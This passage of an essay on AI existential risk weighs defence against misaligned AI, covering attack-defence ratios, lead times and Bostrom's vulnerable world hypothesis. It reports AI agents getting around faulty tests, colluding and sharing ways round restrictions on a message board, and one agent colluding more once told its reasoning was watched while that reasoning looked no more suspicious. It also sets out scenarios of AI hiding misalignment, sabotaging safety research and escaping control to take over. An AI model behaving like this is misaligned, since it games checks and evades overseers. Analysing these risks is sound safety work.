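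Agents can also learn to break rules from each other without conspiring. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) describes 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, in which agents were given programming exercises that included a faulty test. They were told not to get around the test, and could report the fault instead. In one experiment, 94 per cent of agents broke the rule after seeing that a colleague's shortcut had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only legitimate work. In another, 59 of 172 agents cheated even though an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution.

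Some of Vaid's results support Drexler. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In networks of 256 agents, a planted violation raised the rule-breaking rate from 11 to 30 per cent over several rounds, but warnings from honest agents limited the spread. A mixed group with a few reliable members may therefore be much safer than a uniform one.

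Collusion has also happened outside experiments. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) report finding about 18,000 public posts by agents that identified themselves as belonging to OpenAI. The agents used the posts to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe that OpenAI noticed and kept quiet. The agents were trying to do well on their tasks, not to seize power, but they could communicate freely, which Drexler's design is meant to prevent.

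*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording agents' messages, actions and use of shared memory, since deterrence requires a credible chance of detection. Just telling agents about the monitoring seems to achieve little. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested agents making market decisions and found that such notices generally reduced collusion only marginally. One agent, which the researchers had indirectly prompted to collude, colluded significantly more after they told it they would monitor its thoughts. Its written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before.

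### Would failed attacks give a warning?

Defenders who are slow to organise may still have enough time if the first attacks fail, as a computational physicist who blogs as titotal expects. All complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, so early human-level AI will probably have both, especially at tasks such as world conquest that nobody trained it for. Any plan to take over the world would also include steps that calculation alone cannot settle in advance, so the AI would have to experiment, which takes time and might attract attention.

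Like Toby Ord, titotal thinks some misaligned systems would attack too soon, because stronger systems with different aims might overtake them. Barten and Martin add that an AI might overestimate its chances or pursue a smaller aim without thinking about the wider consequences. After each failure, titotal expects people to restrict AI, watch it more closely and spend more on safety.

In one of titotal's scenarios, one AI in a million is friendly at first and only one in a billion is capable of conquering the world, so almost every rebellion fails. People respond, and the friendly share rises to one in a thousand and then to a half, while the capable share stays at one in a billion because better monitoring cancels out the growth in computing power. The outcome depends mostly on the capable share staying that small. But ability isn't distributed at random among AIs, and if one copy of a new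 model can defeat humanity, perhaps all the others can too. The scenario also needs time for several rounds of failure and reform. titotal thought human-level AI was at least decades away, which now looks much too slow.

Alexander's case for optimism is that before anyone builds an AI that can invent a weapon to kill everyone, there should be less capable systems that are still as clever as Einstein and willing to do useful work. These systems could have all the computers, data and experiments they needed, while the dangerous one would have to develop its weapon alone and in secret. They might warn that a certain virus could become a terrible weapon, and millions of them could work on vaccines before any hostile system was able to make it. Even without an earlier failed attack, this would give defenders lead time, the interval between learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being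 able to use it.

The main objection, which Alexander sets out at length, is that a capable misaligned system would wait. Similarly, a clever American who secretly supported the Soviet Union would have acted like a patriot, joined the CIA and waited for an opportunity, rather than announcing it in the town square or attacking the nearest army base. Developers will find the bugs that make an AI fail openly but miss those that make it good at hiding its misalignment. The useful systems might be hiding theirs too, in which case their vaccines and safety research could contain deliberate mistakes.

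A failed attack requires an AI clever enough to want power and try to seize it, but not clever enough to see that it will lose. One reader of titotal's post doubted that AI would stay at that level for long, or pass through it at all. Competition gives a misaligned system a reason to hurry only if its successors will have different aims; otherwise it can wait for them. It might even help a successor with different aims in return for a share of what that successor gains. Alexander thinks AI will probably become single-minded gradually, so that useful but muddled systems come first, but he still puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 33 per cent.

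People also have to pass a warning on and then act on it. News of the Medicare breach took months to reach the Australian government, and if Von Arx and colleagues are right about the message board, OpenAI did not disclose that warning at all. Alexander fears that if one cake-making robot went mad, its manufacturer would insist that the others were fine, as car companies have done with faulty cars. The public might then swing from ignoring the danger to overreacting, as it did with the coronavirus.

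## How large an advantage do defenders need?

Aligned systems that are free to defend people also need enough resources to win. Nobody has measured the required defence ratio for a conflict with AI, but Boaz Barak and Ryan Greenblatt gave rough numbers in the comments on Barak's essay.

### Fifty attackers and 5,000 defenders

Greenblatt asked about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Greenblatt thought 50 biologists intent on causing as much damage as possible could make them in about ten years, given plenty of money and if nobody stopped the project. In Greenblatt's view, most people would then probably die, with a substantial chance that more than 95 per cent would. Another reader thought the organisms would be too hard to make and that people would eventually find countermeasures.

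Barak said that he was not a biologist but that the attackers' advantage could not be infinite. He thought the defenders would have "a good shot" if 5,000 experts worked to foresee and prepare for whatever the 50 attackers might try. He added that governments could keep people at home for weeks or months and hand out gas masks while the experts looked for a solution, which he considered realistic because governments had imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. One reader objected that those measures worked only because the virus was not deadlier, and that they used up political goodwill that governments might need next time.

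Greenblatt agreed that the advantage defenders needed was finite but thought it could be larger than Barak supposed. Just keeping deaths below 30 per cent might take more than 5,000 experts. To stop attackers from killing 90 per cent of people, defenders would probably need a ratio above 10 to 1, and the required ratio could be "plausibly much larger than 100x" during some intermediate period of technological development.

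Even the lower of these figures would be hard to meet. If aligned systems spend a tenth of their compute on defence, the inequality given earlier limits misaligned systems to about 1 per cent of all compute when the required ratio is 10, and to about 0.1 per cent when it is 100. Barak's example has a ratio of 100 to 1, so he and Greenblatt disagree more about whether that ratio would be enough than about how large an advantage defenders need.

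The number of experts may also be the wrong measure of each side's advantage. Barak said he was not at all sure that intelligence was the bottleneck for either side. If the limit is how fast factories can make a medicine, another 5,000 experts will add little.

### From 90 per cent to everyone

The advantage defenders need depends on which outcome they are trying to prevent. Barak thought killing 99 per cent of people would be perhaps ten times harder than killing 90 per cent, because the last survivors are the hardest to reach. Greenblatt thought it would be closer to twice as hard.

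The gap between those two guesses greatly affects how hard it would be to cause extinction. Going from 90 to 99 per cent killed cuts the number of survivors tenfold. Reducing eight billion people to 5,000, the threshold in the forecasting tournament described earlier, takes a little over five such cuts after the first 90 per cent have died. The whole task would be about 160,000 times as hard as killing 90 per cent if each cut multiplied the necessary effort by ten, and about 37 times as hard if each cut doubled it. Neither man proposed extending his guess this far, and Greenblatt expected the factor to change along the way.

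Barak supported his view by observing that terrorists find it much harder to kill a thousand people in one attack than in many small ones, so the difficulty of an attack seems to rise faster than the damage. Greenblatt thought this evidence was weak, since terrorists may gain little from killing more people once an attack has made the news. A misaligned AI that wanted everyone dead would not have that reason to stop.

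An AI may not need to kill nearly everyone to take over. In Greenblatt's example, it starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and destroys 99.95 per cent of its adversaries. If their resources shrink in proportion, the survivors have about 0.05 per cent of the original total, half as much as the AI. It could then grow faster than they do and deal with them later. Barak's S-shaped curve, on which the last few people are very hard to kill, is much less reassuring if the attacker can win by killing only 90 or 99 per cent of people.

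Even so, Greenblatt thought people might well win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans. The outcome would depend heavily on which AI systems the defenders could use, since some of their own might be misaligned. Once technology had reached its limits, Greenblatt did not expect defence to be at a large disadvantage, though it might be extremely expensive. People might have to live inside sealed laboratories or become computer emulations of themselves. Stopping the rogue AI early would avoid these measures.

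### Why attack can gain first and defence later

Barak treats a change in technology as scaling the effort an attack needs up or down. But the required ratio can also change when the technology stays the same and both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in several kinds of conflict, this growth in investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Half a wall along a country's border is nearly useless, because an invader can walk round it, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's successful plan in 1940 took advantage of the gap. If both sides had had twice the resources, the French might have done much better.

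In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model of an invasion, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border, and neither side gains from putting more than one unit of troops at a single point. To break through, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at that point. If each side has one unit in total, the defender must spread it out at 0.1 per point. The attacker can send its whole unit to one point, lose 0.2 and get 0.8 through. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at every point, and even a full unit of attackers cannot break through.

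Their second model concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. A defender who spends D units finds and repairs D flaws, leaving a fraction (10 − D) / 10. An attacker who spends A units finds A flaws, of which the defender will have missed, on average,

A × (10 − D) / 10

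for any A and D up to ten. The table works this out for equal spending, and adds how much an attacker would have to spend to expect one usable flaw.

| Effort by each side | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Effort needed to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough |

When both sides increase their effort from one unit to five, the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect to find nearly triples. An attacker with two units can still expect to find a usable flaw against a defender with five, so the defender needs an advantage of more than 2.5 to 1 to prevent this. Once the defender has found almost all the flaws, extra effort by the attacker mostly turns up flaws that are already repaired.

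The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. New software makes the defender's job harder, because the defender then has to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

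- A fully defended point is safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At lower levels of investment, some points are likely to have gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any of them.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Each missile then has a 9 per cent chance of getting through. On average, 0.9 missiles get through out of ten, and nine get through out of 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. A solid wall of interceptors would reverse the trend, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might be able to form such a wall.

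AI makes these effects more important because both sides can increase their effort very quickly by copying software. Greenblatt likewise expects a dangerous intermediate period and a better position for defence at the limit. But in the model, defenders end up safe only if they can cover everything an attacker might try. That is plausible for one piece of software with a fixed number of flaws, but much less plausible for all the weapons that a superintelligence might invent. Even defenders who will eventually be safe still have to survive the intermediate period.

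### Defending against every threat at once

One commenter on Barak's essay expected superintelligent systems to produce about a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies. Aligned systems would have to find a defence against each one in time, and the commenter thought they would probably fail at least once. The commenter also noted that humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with several close calls.

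Barak answered that this seemed to assume an infinite advantage for attackers. The commenter said it did not, and gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Deflecting it would have taken finite effort and knowledge, but far more than anyone then could have gathered in a few years.

If defenders face ten independent threats and have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each, their chance of stopping all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. Raising the chance for each threat to 99 per cent raises the chance of stopping all ten to about 90 per cent. To keep the risk that any threat succeeds to 3 per cent, defenders need about a 99.7 per cent chance of stopping each one, and to keep it to 1 per cent they need about 99.9 per cent.

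The number ten is arbitrary, and the calculation is easy to misuse. A technology that sounds dangerous may not work, nobody may try to use it, or it may kill too few people to cause an existential catastrophe. The 95 per cent has to include all these cases as well as successful defence. The commenter was also unsure whether the argument put too heavy a burden on optimists.

A stronger reply is that one defence can work against many threats, so the threats are not independent. A system that detects people secretly buying laboratory equipment may stop ten different biological weapons, and so may a ban that keeps misaligned systems from obtaining compute. Suppose a shared defence stops every threat 90 per cent of the time, and when it fails, defenders have an even chance of stopping each one. They still stop each threat 95 per cent of the time on average, but their chance of stopping all ten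 is about 90 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the threats were independent.

However, the chance of stopping all ten threats cannot be higher than the chance of stopping the hardest one. Even if a single defence decided the outcome for all ten, a 95 per cent chance of success would leave a 5 per cent risk, which is too high for a low estimate. If a shared defence fails, for example because it is an AI system that turns out to be misaligned, people also lose their protection against all ten threats at once.

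The single domain theorem, mentioned earlier, leads to a similar conclusion without using probabilities, because defenders fail if they lose even one domain that allows a takeover. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin give the example of an AI that escapes from its training environment and persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon once and threatens to do so again unless people obey. Strong defences in other domains, such as excellent vaccines and well-protected banks, would not help.

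Defenders are in a better position than the theorem suggests, because an attack in a single domain usually has several steps and defenders need to stop only one. If they have an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping the AI at each of three steps (escape, copying and firing), the attack has a 2.7 per cent chance of success. But if the AI tried ten such routes once each, it would have a 24 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Barten and Martin list hacking, manipulating people and inventing new technology among the domains that might matter, and say it is unclear how good an AI would have to be at any one of them.

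### How much warning would defenders have?

Barak argues that if aligned systems are dominant enough, they will discover dangerous new technologies first, which gives people time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the companies that spend the most on training might reach a dangerous capability before anyone else.

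Better chips and algorithms keep making AI cheaper to train. Training an image classifier to a given accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. This lets people with less money build what only the largest companies could before, but it also lets those companies build something better with the same budget. Suppose a model that can design a dangerous weapon costs 1 billion dollars to train today and the price falls tenfold each year. A company with 1 billion dollars can build it now, a company with 10 million dollars can build it in two years, and a hobbyist with 10,000 dollars can build it in five. Meanwhile, the first company can use this model and its successors to prepare defences.

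That advantage shrinks as models approach a performance ceiling, where further improvement no longer helps with the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company gains almost nothing by spending more on a better one, and its competitors catch up. If a moderately good model can already design a deadly toxin, a better model may not help defenders much in finding a cure.

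If AI performance reaches a ceiling, the richest companies can still run more copies of their models than others can. Pilz and colleagues think this could give defenders a substantial advantage in tasks that favour defence or are at least balanced. For example, many copies can search software for flaws in parallel. Biology may favour attackers too strongly for extra copies to be enough. Some specialised biological models also need little compute to train, so the largest companies may not reach every dangerous capability first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model developed in the same year.

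The leading AI developer doesn't stay ahead of its large rivals for long. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-4 led a combined index of AI capabilities for about a year, but since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. Stanford HAI (2026), a university research institute, reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in chess-style ratings based on human votes. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. So a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its model may have only weeks before a rival's model has it too.

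The lead over people who download open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can copy and modify, is longer. The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at about three months. Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

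In computer security, the gap between open-weight and frontier models may be a little wider. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed six to seven months for a newer open model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has grown.

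All these figures are rough. Epoch AI's four months corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. A range of four to eight months is probably the most precise estimate anyone can give.

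This is enough time to repair many programs, but only about half of the year allowed in the earlier example for developing a vaccine and delivering it to everyone. Defenders also lose some of this time before they start. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice a dangerous capability until a model is already widely available, and that governments may have to pay for defences that companies have no reason to build. Defenders' own work can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars each.

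Another commenter on Barak's essay doubted that aligned systems would be ahead at all. The commenter argued that companies that are careful about alignment will be somewhat slower, so the most powerful systems at any given time may be misaligned. Barak disagreed, again because he expects markets to reward alignment.

Lead time mainly protects against other people's systems. If the first dangerous AI is the leading developer's own newest model, defenders have only older, weaker models to use against it, and a six-month lead over open models does not help. Pilz and colleagues also recognise that a company that cannot control its best model can hardly rely on it for defence.

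### Has the balance been stable in the past?

History might show whether new technology tends to upset the balance. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that it rarely does, and that anyone who expects AI to be different therefore needs strong evidence. Tabarrok gives three examples:

- **Computing.** The cost of computation has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s. Criminals now carry more computing power in their pockets than the largest companies once had, yet viruses and ransomware have not come to threaten a large share of the internet economy. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the economy and the internet's share of it.
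- **War.** The share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013 varied greatly but had almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.
- **Biology.** The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore creates problems for its users too, which gives them a reason to look for defences.

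The data on war are the least convincing. As several readers pointed out, deaths depend on how much a nation will sacrifice before it gives up. Losses in the First World War were enormous even though defence had the advantage. The graph also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes swings of several orders of magnitude look modest. One reader remarked that a return to normal would be little comfort if deaths from pandemics first rose ten-thousandfold.

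The computing example has a different problem, which is that people put valuable things online only if they can protect them, so the losses will look tolerable whatever the balance between attack and defence. The balance in code-breaking has changed enormously. A few centuries ago, one hired expert had a decent chance of reading a rival's secret letters. By the Second World War, breaking codes took teams of geniuses. Today anyone can download free encryption software that probably no government can break directly. This contradicts Tabarrok's claim of stability but supports the broader case for optimism, because the change favoured defenders.

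The biological record is short, because genome sequencing had been cheap for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote. A fall in price from 1,000 times to 100 times what a terrorist can afford does not change what the terrorist can do. The whole historical record is also a biased sample, since nobody would be alive to study it if an earlier technology had wiped out humanity.

Cullen O'Keefe suggested looking at territory instead of deaths. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30 per cent of the world's land. O'Keefe was 99 per cent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 per cent. Over the very long run, then, the strongest groups have been able to take and hold a growing share of land. Territory is an imperfect measure too, because states also grow through marriage, purchase and the settlement of land that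 few people defend.

O'Keefe also argued that the deadliest wars had become deadlier over time. A reader replied that a few huge wars dominate the figures, which makes it very hard to tell a trend from chance. O'Keefe later said that this reply had moved him significantly towards the reader's position, so his original argument deserves little weight.

His most important objection is to Tabarrok's explanation for stability. Human attackers need defences against their own weapons because they have the same weaknesses as their victims, but an AI does not breathe, eat or catch diseases. It could attack human biology without first working out how to protect itself. It might also keep its inventions secret, build weapons that people could not operate, or win before anyone had time to copy them. The pressure that made human attackers develop defences would then be much weaker.

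The AI would still depend on people for as long as they ran the power stations and repaired the servers. If it killed them with a disease, it would eventually shut down too, so a system that understood this would have a reason to wait. One reader replied that a superintelligence might build its own self-sustaining infrastructure faster than people expect, perhaps using engineered organisms instead of robots.

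## Is there a cheap technology that could end civilisation?

Outnumbering attackers helps little if one person can kill billions with equipment from a hardware shop. The defence argument therefore depends on the premise that no such technology can be discovered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known challenge to that premise.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

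Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

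Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret. But he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and use informers and police raids to find what people had hidden. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

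Real nuclear bombs are hard to make, but this was not obvious in advance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about 50,000 dollars if bought as electricity. A large modern American bomb costs even less per kilotonne, about 8,000 dollars. The main obstacle for a would-be bomb-maker is that the nuclear material is scarce.

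### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features of the present world:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
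- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on global problems, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
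|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain strong incentives to use very destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3 |
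| 0 | Well-meaning people set off a hidden danger by accident | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

Experts do make large mistakes about new technology, so the accidental kind is less far-fetched than it sounds. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatonnes. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. During the Second World War, scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the earlier one.

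A large majority of aligned systems would help most against a malicious minority. It would help less if states or consumers caused the damage by following ordinary incentives, since their AI systems might be doing what they asked.

The danger from malicious attacks depends on both how easy they are and how destructive they are. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease in that time that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

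Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, better policing and governance might protect civilisation.

The hypothesis also covers catastrophes well short of extinction. By "devastation" Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept the original version and still give a low estimate of existential risk, if they thought the worst weapons would kill a fifth of humanity and leave the rest able to recover.

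### Recipes for ruin

In a 2025 essay, Michael Nielsen describes a more extreme version, which he calls a "recipe for ruin". This is a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people. Bostrom's black ball, by contrast, could be expensive. Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus, mirror bacteria and easily made nuclear weapons, though he says nobody yet knows of a working recipe. Superintelligence might quickly find one that people would have taken centuries to discover, or would never have discovered.

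A recipe for ruin would be dangerous whoever controlled the AI that found it. An obedient system could give it to a member of a doomsday cult, or to an army that wanted to threaten its enemies. Nielsen thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find it implausible that AI would escape human control. This objection applies to some of the low estimates described earlier, including Belrose and Pope's, because they exclude misuse.

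Nielsen is right that doubts about rogue AI are not enough to justify a low estimate of the total risk. But his argument does not show how likely a recipe for ruin is. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thought the vulnerable world hypothesis extremely unlikely. Nielsen thought it likely, and neither could prove his view. Still, uncertainty alone can make a low estimate hard to defend. Someone who sees a 20 per cent chance that AI will find a recipe for ruin this century can put the resulting risk below 3 per cent only if they think humanity would then have a better than 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

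Nielsen uses fire to counter the common intuition that immense destruction cannot be cheap. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, and it may cause billions of dollars in damage. In 2014, fire caused about $55 billion in losses in the United States, even though the country spent $273 billion on protection. Fire is also a success for defence, since it does not threaten civilisation, but people had millennia to develop those protections and plenty of small fires to learn from.

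The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that institutions adapt as threats appear. Governments could control the equipment for making DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences, and use police and intelligence agencies to find attackers. Superintelligent systems could help them. Governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and to nuclear weapons with the non-proliferation treaty. Nielsen says that for every lasting problem like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame. He also imagines telling someone in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. That person would probably have predicted ruin, but people developed the rule of law and democracy.

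Nielsen expects this approach to work well in the short term, but he objects that it requires AI to improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Even experts can fail to see a sudden advance coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. A simple weapon can also be very difficult to defend against, and a defence may not arrive at the same time as the weapon.

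How convincing this argument is depends on how quickly AI can turn ideas into working weapons. Institutions may have time to see the danger and respond if superintelligent systems still need years of laboratory experiments, but they may not if the systems can do most of the work by calculation.

### Would aligned systems find it first?

Boaz Barak rejects the hypothesis because he expects dominant aligned systems to discover dangerous technologies first. His example of such a technology in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* is a cheaper way of making nuclear weapons.

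In Bostrom's story, the well-meaning Szilard discovers the bomb first, but this does not save anyone because he has no defence to build and cannot explain the danger without spreading it. Early discovery helps when people can use the time, for instance to make a vaccine or to restrict a rare ingredient. Governments can watch for enriched uranium, but the bomb in the story is made from glass and metal, which they cannot realistically remove from the economy.

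Barak also points out that Bostrom wrote before the COVID-19 restrictions, which are good evidence that states can do more in an emergency than many people expected. But such restrictions are much less useful for stopping an attack before it happens. A lockdown can slow a disease even if many people break the rules, whereas preventive policing fails if it misses one capable group. Governments also imposed the pandemic restrictions after the virus had begun to spread. In Bostrom's scenario, a laboratory publishes a result and a blogger explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system able to stop every attempt would take years to build.

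States may lack the political will to act even when everyone knows about the danger. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war could destroy them, but decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom considers the reply that a greater danger would have prompted more effort, and calls this "rather shaky ground" on which to rest the fate of civilisation.

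### Aum Shinrikyo and the argument from history

As described earlier, Holden Karnofsky argues from history that nobody bent on widespread destruction has yet achieved it alone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is an important test of this argument because it had money, educated members and an apocalyptic aim.

Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the cult from a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s to an organisation with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. After a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, the cult tried to cause it instead. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and repeatedly released what it hoped were deadly biological agents, but these attacks apparently harmed nobody. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and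 injured thousands.

Much of what is known about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on accounts from key members of the cult. Bleek concludes that the programme had so many faults that fixing any one would probably not have been enough. The man in charge had done doctoral work in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

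This supports Karnofsky's claim about the past. It is less reassuring about the future, because Bleek attributes the failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. A more careful group might do better, and so might an equally careless one with an AI to correct its mistakes. But the AI would have to provide more than facts, since much of what the cult lacked was practical skill.

The case also gives reason to doubt that failed attacks will provide a useful warning. When neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, the police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

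*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) gives another reason why nobody has succeeded. At least a few of the world's eight billion people will want to kill everyone, but such an attack is much harder for one person than for a group, and few belief systems would persuade a whole group to attempt it. RISE, a group of radical environmentalists, did plan to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though possible in theory. Obedient AI agents could weaken this protection by letting one person do the work of a team without recruiting anyone.

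Reducing the number of such people may help less than it seems. Bostrom notes that nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, so devastating civilisation could take one attacker or many thousands. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers covers about three-tenths of one power of ten, so it lowers the chance of devastation by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Similarly, cutting misaligned AI's share of compute from 2 to 1 per cent matters a great deal if defenders are close to the compute ratio they need, but only a little if they could need anywhere from 3 to 3 million times as much compute as the misaligned AI.

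### Near-misses and missing observers

Karnofsky's argument is about individuals and small groups, but states have had the means to devastate civilisation for decades, and experts disagree about how close they came to doing it. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on past near-misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war had been between one in three and one in two. The scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

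If Kennedy was right, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 owes a lot to luck and is poor evidence that institutions can control dangerous technology. But that would not show that mass destruction is cheap, because nuclear weapons still require the resources of a state. Even a full nuclear war might not cause extinction.

Another objection is that people can only observe histories in which somebody survived. If 100 planets like Earth each had a 50 per cent chance of extinction during their twentieth century, about 50 would still have historians, all of whom would report that their species had never gone extinct. Historians on safe planets would report the same. On this reasoning, humanity's survival is weak evidence of how dangerous its past was, though philosophers dispute how far this reasoning holds.

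The objection is much weaker for disasters that leave survivors. If one person could easily kill everyone, somebody would probably have tried, partly failed and killed a hundred million people instead, leaving billions alive to record it. No individual has done anything like this without an army or a government, so Karnofsky's evidence largely holds despite the objection.

Some people argue that recipes for ruin must be impossible, because otherwise one would already have destroyed us. Nielsen thinks this argument is reasonable for dangers that nature could easily produce by chance. But even in billions of years, random natural processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones.

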